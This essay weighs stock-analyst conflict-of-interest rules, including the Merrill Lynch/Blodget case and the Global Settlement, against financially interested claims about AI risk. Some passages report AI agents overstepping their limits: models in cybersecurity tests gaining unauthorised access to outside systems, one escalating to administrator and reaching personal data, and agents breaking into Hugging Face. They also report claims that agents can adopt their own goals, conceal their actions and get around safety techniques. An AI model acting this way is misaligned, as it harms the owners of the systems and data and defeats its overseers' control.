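# Conflict-of-interest rules for claims about AI safety, judged by the record of stock-analyst regulation

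## The problem of interested claims, on Wall Street and in AI

Stock-analyst regulation governs people who publish advice on which shares to buy and sell. The United States tightened these rules sharply in 2002 and 2003, after the dot-com boom collapsed. Brokerage firms had been collecting fees from the companies their analysts rated and stood to make more money when the ratings were favorable, but the public took the ratings for impartial advice.

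Claims about artificial intelligence raise a similar worry. Many of the people who tell the public about AI's capabilities or dangers own shares in the companies that build it, or live on a salary, grant or contract that could shrink if opinion turned. An *interested claim* is a public statement by someone who stands to gain or lose money depending on whether others believe it. Regulators changed the rules for stock analysts' interested claims on known dates, so researchers could measure what happened afterward. Those results are useful to study before anyone writes similar rules for AI.

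### Banks, underwriters and recommendations

An investment bank raises money for companies by finding buyers for their new shares and bonds, and it advises them on mergers and acquisitions. It earns its fees deal by deal, so it needs company executives to keep choosing it over its rivals.

An underwriter is an investment bank that manages a company's share offering by gathering orders from investors, recommending a price and selling the shares. It is typically paid a percentage of the offering price, according to the *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets.

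To make a stock recommendation, an analyst estimates a company's prospects from its expected earnings, revenue and cash flow, judges whether the share price is too low or too high, and sums up that judgment in a label such as buy, hold or sell. Each firm picks and defines its own labels, so one firm's "accumulate" may be another's "buy".

A *sell-side analyst* works for a brokerage or investment bank and publishes recommendations for its customers. Firms usually give this research away, according to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, the SEC's guide for investors, so another part of the firm has to pay for it. Investment banking is an obvious source of the money, but a company is unlikely to hire an underwriter whose analyst dislikes its stock, and an existing client may leave over a bad report.

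### The Blodget case

Henry Blodget ran internet-stock research at Merrill Lynch, a New York brokerage firm and investment bank, from early 1999 to the end of 2001. On April 8, 2002, Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, announced a court order against the firm and accused its analysts of "privately disparaging companies while publicly recommending their stocks", CNN/Money reported in *Merrill ordered to reform ratings* (2002). Spitzer's evidence was the analysts' own email. The SEC's *Complaint* against Blodget, filed a year later, sets out the messages in more detail.

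Merrill's analysts gave each stock two ratings from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), one for the next twelve months and one for the longer term. A 1 meant that the analyst expected the price to rise by more than 20%, and a "3-1" meant neutral for now, buy for later. Blodget did not rate any internet stock 4 or 5 in three years. A junior analyst told one banking client's managers that the scale ran from 1 to 5, "but we don't cover anything below a 3".

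Late in 2000 Merrill's research managers asked every stock analyst to list what they had done for the investment bankers that year. Blodget estimated that his group had worked on deals that brought in about $115 million. According to the SEC, these contributions affected the analysts' evaluations and therefore their pay.

Merrill's coverage of GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, is one example. In September 2000 Merrill won the job of arranging a private share sale for GoTo's European subsidiary, and in connection with that job it began preparing research on GoTo. In November a junior analyst wrote to Blodget that there was "no reason to own now", and complained that ordinary customers were losing their retirement savings because Merrill did not want to anger GoTo's finance chief. Research managers favoured a 3-2 rating, but a banker wanted a 3-1 as soon as the share price reached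 $10. The price reached $10, and Blodget opened coverage at 3-1 on January 11, 2001. When a client emailed him that day to ask what was so interesting about GoTo "except banking fees", Blodget replied "nothin".

In May GoTo's executives told a Merrill banker that they were leaning towards another firm for their next share offering. Within hours an analyst had sent Blodget a draft downgrade, which he welcomed with an obscenity about GoTo. Merrill published the downgrade on June 6, the same morning GoTo announced a group of underwriters that did not include Merrill.

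InfoSpace, the better-known example, is a little less clear-cut than its reputation. Merrill gave this internet services company its top rating, 1-1, through almost all of 2000 and kept it on a "Favored 15" list from March, while the price fell from $140 in January to under $14 in mid-December. On October 20 a Merrill financial consultant asked Blodget about the firm's $100 price target for the stock, which was then trading in the $20 range. Blodget told the analyst in charge to reset the target and "rip this piece of junk off whatever list it's on". That remark does not prove he thought the stock worthless, because later the same morning, after the consultant sent a more reassuring reading of InfoSpace's annual report, Blodget said he would still like to cut the target "to $30 or something". A rise from the low twenties to $30 would have earned a 1 on Merrill's own scale. The exchange does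 show that he thought the published target absurd, and customers went on seeing the stock on the favoured list until December.

Merrill denied everything at first. In a statement, it called the emails "only one piece of a continuous conversation", pointed out that virtually all the internet stocks it covered carried its highest risk grade, and said that analysts' pay was not tied directly to banking deals. The emails are real, but the claim that they show fraud remains an allegation. Merrill settled with New York on May 21, 2002, before the court had made any findings of fact, according to the Idaho Department of Finance's *Settlement Agreement* (2002) with Merrill. Blodget settled with the SEC the following April. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and he accepted a permanent bar from the securities industry, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated;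 Henry M. Blodget* (2003).

### Conflict, bias and being wrong

It is easy to slide from "he was paid by the bankers" to "he was biased" to "he was wrong". These are separate charges.

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a financial or personal stake could reasonably affect someone's judgement, whether or not it does. This definition follows *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO warned that a conflict does not necessarily mean that the analyst or the research is biased. *Bias* is a measurable tilt in what people say. Merrill's $115 million was a conflict, and would have been one even if every rating had been honest. The emails are evidence of bias, because they let outsiders compare what an analyst published with what the analyst thought.

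Whether a claim is wrong is a separate question from whether money influenced it. GoTo, which Blodget had privately agreed was interesting only for its fees, traded at about $10 when he began coverage and closed at $23.90 on May 22. A customer who bought on the tainted rating at the start would have more than doubled their money in under five months, while InfoSpace buyers lost nearly everything. Interested claims can turn out true and disinterested ones false, so whether a speaker got a couple of calls right is weak evidence of whether money influenced them.

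Emails like Blodget's rarely come to light, so researchers usually look for bias by comparing *affiliated analysts*, whose employers do banking work for the company they rate, with other analysts who rate the same stock. They call any extra optimism among the affiliated analysts *affiliation bias*. This optimism can have an innocent explanation. In its case against Blodget, the SEC said that his group vetoed banking deals when it could not support a favourable rating. If analysts turn away companies they dislike, the bank's clients will be companies its analysts already like, and affiliated ratings will run high even if every rating is honest.

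People who argue about AI also disagree about which came first, the interest or the belief. Some hold that equity and salaries have distorted what the industry and its critics say. Others answer that people work for AI companies, invest in them, or campaign against them because of what they already believed, and that pointing at someone's shares is a way to avoid answering their argument. Each explanation can be true of different people, and a list of who owns what cannot show which one applies to whom.

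### Who speaks about AI, and what they have at stake

Interested claims about AI are mainly of two types. A *safety claim* is about how dangerous or how well controlled an AI system is, and a *capability claim* is about what the system can do. Many claims are both. For example, a company that announces that its model finds software flaws better than human experts is advertising a skill and describing a hazard.

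*Developers* are the companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Their financial interest is in equity and future sales. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It let staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*, 2026). So an employee who publishes on AI risk may also own shares whose price moves with the public's view of AI, whatever the employee's motives.

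*Investors* have fund positions. A venture fund with money in a developer gains if people expect rapid progress, and a fund that has bet against AI stocks gains if they don't. Ordinary savers can have a stake too. Revell (2026) noted in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds and workplace retirement plans could soon hold the company's shares. Nearly everyone with a pension would then have some interest, so a rule that counted any holding as a conflict would cover too many people to be useful.

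*Commentators* include journalists, academics, campaigners, newsletter writers and think-tank staff. They may also hold shares, but their financial interests are more often salaries, grants, speaking fees and subscriptions. A researcher has a reason to find alarming things if their grant comes from a funder alarmed about AI, and a reason not to if their institute takes industry money.

*Evaluators* are outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims. Their position is the closest to a Wall Street analyst's, since the developer may pay for their work and can often decide whether to hire them again or give them access to its next model. Dependence on access can make an analyst defer to the company, as a case at Merrill illustrates. According to the SEC's separate complaint against the firm, in February 2001 a Merrill analyst emailed an unpublished report on Tyco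 to Tyco's finance chief, signed the email "LOYAL TYCO EMPLOYEE", and promised not to release the report before hearing back.

Bankers on Wall Street pressed analysts mostly towards optimism, so researchers knew which bias to look for. AI developers have reasons to lean both ways. Assurances that a model is safe please customers and regulators, while warnings that AI is dangerous may make the product sound powerful, or bring in rules that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. People at the developers reply that frightening customers and inviting regulation would be an unlikely way to sell a product. Because the bias has no agreed direction, critics can easily make almost any statement look self-serving, and researchers have difficulty measuring the bias.

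AI safety claims are also harder to check than stock ratings. A twelve-month rating can be compared with the share price a year later. Some claims about AI capabilities can be tested almost as directly, but the absence of a catastrophe does not settle whether a model "posed a low risk" of one.

Wall Street and AI have also begun to overlap. On the day Anthropic's shares started trading, the brokerage firm Needham was already rating them a "buy", with a price target of $150, as Dina reported. The analyst rules govern that recommendation, but not what the company's chief executive, a podcast guest or a paid evaluator says about its models.

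### Four regulatory tools

US regulators used four tools on the analysts.

A *disclosure rule* requires a speaker to reveal a conflict of interest but not to remove it. For instance, a brokerage firm must state in its research whether it has earned banking fees in the past twelve months from the company it is writing about. The reader then decides how much to discount the advice.

*Certification* is a signed statement that a report gives its author's real view, together with a disclosure of whether the author received any pay in connection with that view. The SEC introduced it for analysts in February 2003. The statement about the author's view adds little information when an analyst signs it, because honest and dishonest analysts sign the same words. Afterwards, though, an email like "nothin" would contradict a signed personal statement.

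A *separation rule* removes or blocks a conflict, for example by barring bankers from supervising analysts or by separating analysts' pay from banking revenue. NASD and the NYSE (2005), then the securities industry's two self-regulatory bodies, explained in a joint report that they kept outright bans for conflicts "too pronounced to be cured by mere disclosure".

*Penalties* are fines, repayment of gains and bans from the industry. Blodget paid a $2 million fine and $2 million in repayment, and was also banned. The largest use of penalties was the *Global Settlement* of 2003 and 2004, in which twelve banks, including Merrill, settled enforcement cases over biased stock research.

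### What the evidence can show

Individual cases, on Wall Street or in AI, can show that someone's public statement differed from their private view, but not how common this is, because investigators and journalists look for such cases where they expect to find them.

Economic theory predicts how a self-interested speaker and an alert listener would behave under each rule. It is useful for finding rules that might backfire, provided real people behave roughly as the model assumes. Share-price and trading records from before the reforms can show whether investors already discounted affiliated analysts' advice, and which investors did not. This helps in judging how much harm the bias did.

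Studies comparing research from before and after 2002 can show whether ratings changed, but they can't easily show why, because the rules came just after a crash that would have made analysts more cautious anyway. Comparing the twelve sanctioned banks with unpunished ones over the same months avoids much of this problem, since all of them faced the same market. However, regulators did not choose the twelve at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

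Experiments test disclosure more directly. Researchers randomly assign some advisers to disclose a conflict of interest and others to keep quiet, then compare the advice and how people act on it. This design isolates cause and effect well, but the participants are usually strangers and the sums are much smaller than a banker's bonus.

For AI, the available evidence consists instead of documented disputes, laws that already cover some of these claims, and the independence rules that auditors and evaluators work under. This evidence can show where a rule like the one for stock analysts would fit and whom it would miss. Any estimate of how much such a rule would change what people say about AI has to rely on the Wall Street record.

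## Documented cases of interested claims about AI

In the autumn of 2026, senior people at Anthropic said that AI might kill everyone, and the company sold investors $81.3 billion of its shares. Much of the recent argument about money and AI safety concerns how those warnings relate to the share sale.

### Anthropic's warnings and its share sale

This round of warnings began in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly backed him. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger put the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he called the risk from current models low.

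Days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and AI companies in democratic countries to commit to common rules. He also wanted some coordination with China. He said Anthropic would give evaluators this access immediately, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

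Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. It filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares, on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic had priced them at $83 and they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

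Anthropic's prospectus startled the journalists who covered it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages on risk among its roughly 300. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It also doubted that any single insurer could cover a catastrophe.

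*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights Anthropic's more concrete disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

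A warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence of candour than the same warning in a blog post. A company promoting its shares doesn't normally volunteer such warnings, but securities law can punish it for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of.

Not everyone found the warnings strong. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere, while Nolan and Mills were comparing it with other companies' prospectuses. Both comparisons seem fair. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan noted, and the prospectus's "could pose" is much milder.

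The stake is public, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses the company's share structure. The seven co-founders hold, through a jointly owned company, a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Anthropic has also adopted something like a separation rule. A trust run by "financially disinterested" trustees elects a majority of the board, so the people who choose most of the directors are not supposed to profit from the share price. Mowshowitz doubts how firm this arrangement is, interpreting it to mean that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

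Such full disclosure did little to settle the argument. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing tech executives' manifestos, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers find either responsible leadership or more huckstering in it, depending on what they already think of him.

### Hype, distraction and capture

Critics make three charges against warnings like these, and often run them together.

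Some critics charge that AI companies' warnings about danger are hype, since a model capable of wiping out humanity would presumably also be capable of routine office work. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. He also found the timing suspicious, because Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, a company report on criminals misusing Claude and Amodei's essay all came within days of each other.

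Critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer or complain about, such as plagiarism and data centres' use of water.

Regulatory capture means that a company bends public rules to its own advantage. If AI is too dangerous for most people to build, the government might let only a few large, well-connected companies build it. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), in the *Washington Examiner*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's AI czar, called the alarm about AI a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

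Karpf's version is harder to answer because he thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. He objects that all the proposals help Anthropic, since the government would make rivals adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Amodei had anticipated this, writing in the same essay that Anthropic had always argued for regulation, even when that got it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and that it had tried to put prudence ahead of profit.

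The prospectus offers a rough test of the charge that Anthropic's warnings are hype. If they were advertising, they should have been strongest when addressed to the people about to buy its shares. Mowshowitz found the reverse. Some of the company's positions have also hurt it. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company was still contesting in court when it filed the prospectus. But that dispute is about how customers may use the models, so it is weak evidence on whether Amodei's extinction warnings are good for sales.

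I find the distraction charge the weakest of the three, on the evidence of what Anthropic published.

Amodei's essay lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption alongside loss of control, and Anthropic told investors that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society. A company trying to distract people from ordinary harms would be unlikely to mention so many.

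### Scott Alexander's reply

The fullest rebuttal came on October 15, when the blogger Scott Alexander called all three charges "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts with no company ties worry just as much, that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His argument about outside experts follows the same logic as the test for affiliation bias on Wall Street. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018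 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Bengio turned to activism the same year. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Three people are too few to generalize from, but LeCun's position is the opposite of what the hype theory predicts for someone with an AI company.

Alexander also lists people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions. This is hard to reconcile with a plot to raise share prices. But people who resign in public are almost by definition the most alarmed of a company's staff, so they can't show what the typical employee thinks.

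The survey shows that fear of AI is common outside the companies, so the companies did not invent it. But this doesn't mean that Amodei's preferred remedy is right, or that he would want it if he ran a smaller firm.

Alexander's evidence about dates is the strongest part of his reply. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk strategy (the transcript is 62 pages) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in tech. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser who proposed a coalition of AI labs working with an international body. Amodei makes the same point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), tracing his work on AI's risks to 2016.

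A financial interest that began in 2021 or later cannot have caused a belief someone held in 2013. Amodei also did not invent the idea of industry-wide coordination for Anthropic's benefit, though by 2017 he already worked at one of the labs that would have belonged to the coalition. The dates don't rule out that money has since affected when he speaks, how high he puts the risk, or which rules he favours and which he leaves out.

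The claim that the plots would be dumb is less convincing. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price three weeks after it warned of extinction, which shows that a company can prosper despite frightening its customers. It doesn't prove the warnings helped, since nobody can know how the shares would have sold without them. Regulatory capture isn't a dumb strategy either. A company can sincerely fear its own product and also prefer rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

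Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that, apart from taking in evaluators, the company will act only if the whole industry does. Someone who trusts Amodei would say Anthropic won't slow down alone because less careful companies would take the lead. Karpf would answer that Anthropic is currently winning, and a leader loses least when everybody slows. Since Anthropic's behaviour fits both explanations, its support for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals would be better evidence of its motives. Karpf points to one candidate, stronger enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and liability for the harm AI products cause.

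*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that by early December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all asking for strict limits on the same day. This doesn't settle whether the requests were sincere or self-interested. Rivals have little reason to help with each other's marketing, but an oligopoly would also be expected to make joint requests for regulation.

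Alexander seems right that the warnings are clearly sincere. His argument is weaker when he treats the charge of capture as the same kind of mistake, because the better critics had already accepted that the warnings were sincere.

### Investors and officials

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Around the same time he founded an investment firm focused on the arrival of such systems, which he disclosed in his biography on the essays' website. When asked about the firm on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said it would understand what was coming better than New York's money managers did.

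Putting money behind a forecast is usually a sign of sincerity, but it also creates a conflict of interest. An investor who holds AI stocks can profit even if the forecast is wrong, because the price rises once enough other people believe it and the investor can sell then.

Sacks, by contrast, plays down the danger. In November 2025, while he was AI czar, the *New York Times* reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, judging that his remaining interests need not keep him from working on AI policy. His spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false and said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

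In September 2026, after he had left that post, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted AI companies to be disciplined by product liability, meaning lawsuits by people whom a product harms, rather than by government approvals. An approval system would probably weigh most on young companies, the kind venture capitalists invest in. But a person who simply distrusts government licensing would take the same position. The charge that Sacks was acting from self-interest therefore has the same gap as his charge against Amodei, because each identifies a motive and assumes that it explains the position.

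### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give governments impartial advice. Its 40 members include academics and people from companies and civil society, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the UN's *Panel Members*.

On September 21, 2026, the panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (UN, 2026), blames neglect of basic cybersecurity. It also raises the more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

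*Byline Times*, a British news site, alleged that an AI panel had close ties to donors who financed the companies it had assessed. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026).

An acknowledged conflict does not prove bias, and it is hard to say which way any bias would run here. The UN panel's brief would be a strange way for friends of OpenAI's funders to protect their investment, though believers in the hype theory would reply that alarming findings make the technology look impressive. On Wall Street, a bank's client wanted a "buy" rating, so an analyst who published a "sell" had clearly not given in to that pressure. No finding the UN panel could publish would clear it of bias in the same way.

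The UN's scientific panel on AI names its funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. But it gives no amounts and doesn't explain how it manages members' interests, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Part of the reason is how governments created the panel. They could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution with no process for setting the panel's rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has a body of member states that decides on such rules, including a conflict-of-interest policy.

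A company's view can get into an independent report through the report's sources as well as through money. The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* traces the UN panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in an Anthropic security project. The blogger is hostile and calls the result marketing, but the complaint about sourcing is valid regardless. A list of donors would not have revealed the panel's reliance on these sources.

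### Philosophers, and one voluntary disclosure

In a 2026 letter, a group of philosophers asked their own journals to require authors to disclose ties to AI companies. The letter gathered more than 150 signatures within days, according to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a sympathetic but uneasy essay about it by another philosopher.

The essayist argues that a philosopher's funding matters because readers can check whether an argument is valid but can't see what its author left out. A funded philosopher may raise convenient questions, spend pages on weak objections and dismiss strong ones in a sentence. Companies can also skew a whole field by paying people who already hold the views they like. Each author is then honest and perhaps correct, but the favoured views get more time, more papers and more readers. Disclosing who paid for each paper wouldn't show readers which papers went unfunded.

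The essayist still thinks the industry's influence on philosophy is small. Most published work in AI ethics is critical of AI, and critical papers are easier to publish. Grants go to people who can describe a problem worth studying. Chatbots have made academics' own jobs harder and may lower their status. The essayist therefore sees a career built on criticizing AI as a conflict of interest too, and thinks the letter's focus on companies leaves out funders such as the Mellon Foundation, which has great power over humanities funding. The essayist is enthusiastic about AI and has taken no money from the industry, but discloses a grant from the John Templeton Foundation and a research consortium at the end of the essay.

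Holden Karnofsky's record suggests that the letter is reasonable in asking authors to disclose "close personal relationships" with companies' employees, a request the essay says goes too far. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy volunteered that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic and is now its president. When Karnofsky later wrote about AI companies, he told readers that his wife held equity in them.

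A rule that covered only salaries and grants would have missed Karnofsky's conflict of interest over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, because he had no shares or pay from OpenAI to declare. The disclosure let readers decide how far to discount his judgement, but it did not remove the conflict, and Open Philanthropy still made the grant.

### Whether stakes predict beliefs

There is little systematic evidence on this question. The survey of 1,580 researchers shows how common worry is among people who mostly don't work for AI companies. The figures Alexander quotes are totals for the whole group, so they can't show whether respondents who own AI shares, consult for a developer or live on safety grants answered differently from the rest.

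Comparing people who have a large stake with people who have almost none looks more promising. Suppose a developer asked its staff and the general public whether AI will make a major scientific discovery by 2030, and far more of the staff said yes.

Such a gap could have at least three causes. Staff may be biased, because their shares are worth more if they are right or if others believe them. There may also be a selection effect, in which people who already expected a great deal from AI were the ones who applied and got hired. Amodei's own history fits this explanation well. Or staff may know more, since they work with models the public hasn't seen. The survey would measure the size of the gap but not how much each cause contributed.

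A second question, about what AI can already do, could help a little. If insiders have better information about today's models, their answers should differ from the public's. But even if the answers matched, staff could still know more than the public about the speed of progress, which a forecast for 2030 depends on.

Comparing employees with large and small equity holdings wouldn't solve the problem, because the largest holdings tend to belong to the earliest recruits, who joined when only believers would. Waiting until 2030 won't solve it either, because that will show only who was right, and a biased forecaster can be right.

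It would help more to ask people the same question before they join a company, while they hold its shares and after they sell them. If they already held the belief before joining, that would suggest selection, and if it faded after they sold, that would suggest bias. Alexander's dated quotations from Amodei amount to the first part of that study for one person. The researchers who studied stock analysts had far more data, because thousands of analysts rated the same stocks and the banking ties were on record.

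## What the analyst rules require, and how they have changed

Most US rules on stock analysts date from May 2002 to April 2003. NASD and the NYSE wrote rules for all their member firms, Congress ordered the two bodies to add more, the SEC made analysts sign certificates, and ten banks accepted stricter terms to settle enforcement cases. Two more banks settled in 2004. In 2007 NASD merged with the NYSE's regulatory arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms under SEC oversight. FINRA has since combined the general rules into a single rule, and a court has released the banks from their stricter terms.

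### The general rules of 2002 and 2003

Two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Michael Oxley and Richard Baker, announced the first proposals in February 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*. Reform was therefore already under way when Spitzer published Merrill's emails two months later. In May the SEC approved a new NASD Rule 2711 and an amended NYSE Rule 472, which were nearly the same in substance.

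Both rules required disclosure and separated analysts from investment banking. Analysts had to reveal conflicts in their reports and public appearances. Bankers could no longer supervise analysts or approve their reports, and firms could not pay analysts for specific banking deals or offer favourable research to win business. The last version of the NASD rule, FINRA's *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, also barred the committee that reviews analysts' pay from counting their contributions to the banking business, which Merrill's research managers had asked analysts to list in 2000.

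An analyst can disclose a conflict to a reporter, but the newspaper can leave it out. Investment Executive's *Proposed analyst restrictions provoke criticism from U.S. media* reports that the NYSE at first wanted to penalize analysts who gave further interviews to journalists who had omitted a disclosure. NASD had also considered penalties but withdrew the idea, and publishers objected to regulators punishing analysts for editors' decisions. The current rule requires analysts to disclose conflicts and firms to keep records of public appearances for three years, but places no requirement on newspapers.

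Congress went further in July 2002 with section 501 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in response to the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 501 required the SEC or the self-regulatory bodies to write rules on analysts' conflicts and specified some of the contents. NASD and the NYSE amended their rules a year later. They barred analysts from meetings where a bank pitches for a company's business, and barred firms from retaliating against an analyst who published unfavourable research on a banking client. Firms also had to disclose client relationships and fees unrelated to investment banking. FINRA can rewrite its own rules if the SEC agrees, but they must still meet the requirements of section 501 unless Congress repeals it.

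The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification covers analysts who write about bonds, while Rules 2711 and 472 covered only those who write about shares, as the GAO pointed out. SEC commissioner Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, describes the regulation as applying to public appearances as well as written reports.

### The Global Settlement

The ten banks that settled in April 2003 paid $487.5 million in penalties, including $100 million that Merrill had already paid, and gave up $387.5 million in gains. They committed another $432.5 million, nearly a third of the total, to buying independent research for customers, and seven of them put $80 million into investor education. These figures, from Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley, add up to just under $1.4 billion, while the GAO puts the total at more than $1.4 billion. Regulators also settled with Blodget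 and with Jack Grubman, a telecoms analyst at Salomon Smith Barney. Grubman paid $15 million and, like Blodget, accepted a permanent ban.

The more lasting part was a list of promises each bank made to the court. The SEC's *Addendum A*, in Deutsche Bank's copy, required the bank to keep research and investment banking physically apart, with separate reporting lines, and to give research its own legal and compliance staff. Managers outside banking set the research budget. Bankers had no say in analysts' pay, their evaluations or which individual companies they covered. Analysts could not pitch for business or join road shows, the presentations a company and its bankers give to investors before a share sale.

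An analyst's pay could not depend "directly or indirectly" on banking revenue, and a significant part of it had to reflect the quality and accuracy of the analyst's research. But pay could still rise with the results of the bank as a whole, which included banking fees, so analysts could earn more when those fees rose.

The strictest term restricted conversations between bankers and analysts. A banker who wanted an analyst's view of a possible deal, or even of market trends, had to ask through research managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer present, a practice known as chaperoning. Nobody could use these conversations to have analysts find deals for the bankers. Analysts could advise the committee that decides whether a bank takes on a deal, but they had to be given a chance to speak to it without the bankers present.

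The addendum required each bank to warn on the first page of every report that it "does and seeks to do business with" the companies it covered, and that this could affect the report's objectivity. Each quarter the bank also had to publish a downloadable file of its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts, with the name of the analyst responsible. Posner noted that the SEC's chairman expected private services to turn these files into report cards.

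The requirement to provide independent research left the bank's conflict in place and added a second opinion, so it doesn't fit any of the four regulatory tools. For five years each bank had to buy research from at least three independent providers. A broker who urged an ordinary customer to trade a covered share had to mention that free independent research was available, and the trade confirmation had to show the bank's rating alongside the independent ones. This obligation ended for most of the banks in July 2009.

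Each bank had to hire a monitor, acceptable to the regulators, to check its compliance. The bank could not dismiss the monitor without the consent of the SEC's staff, and the monitor could do no other work for the bank during the review or for three years after it. So although the bank paid the monitor, it had little power to reward or punish them. According to the GAO, the monitors found that the twelve banks were generally complying.

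### Rule 2241, step by step

FINRA's current rule, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, took effect in two stages, in September and December 2015. It applies to FINRA's members, which are brokerage firms. Under the rule, an analyst is anyone at a member firm, whatever their job title, who is primarily responsible for the substance of a research report or who reports to that person in preparing it. A research report is a written or electronic communication that analyses the shares of individual companies or industries in enough detail to base an investment decision on.

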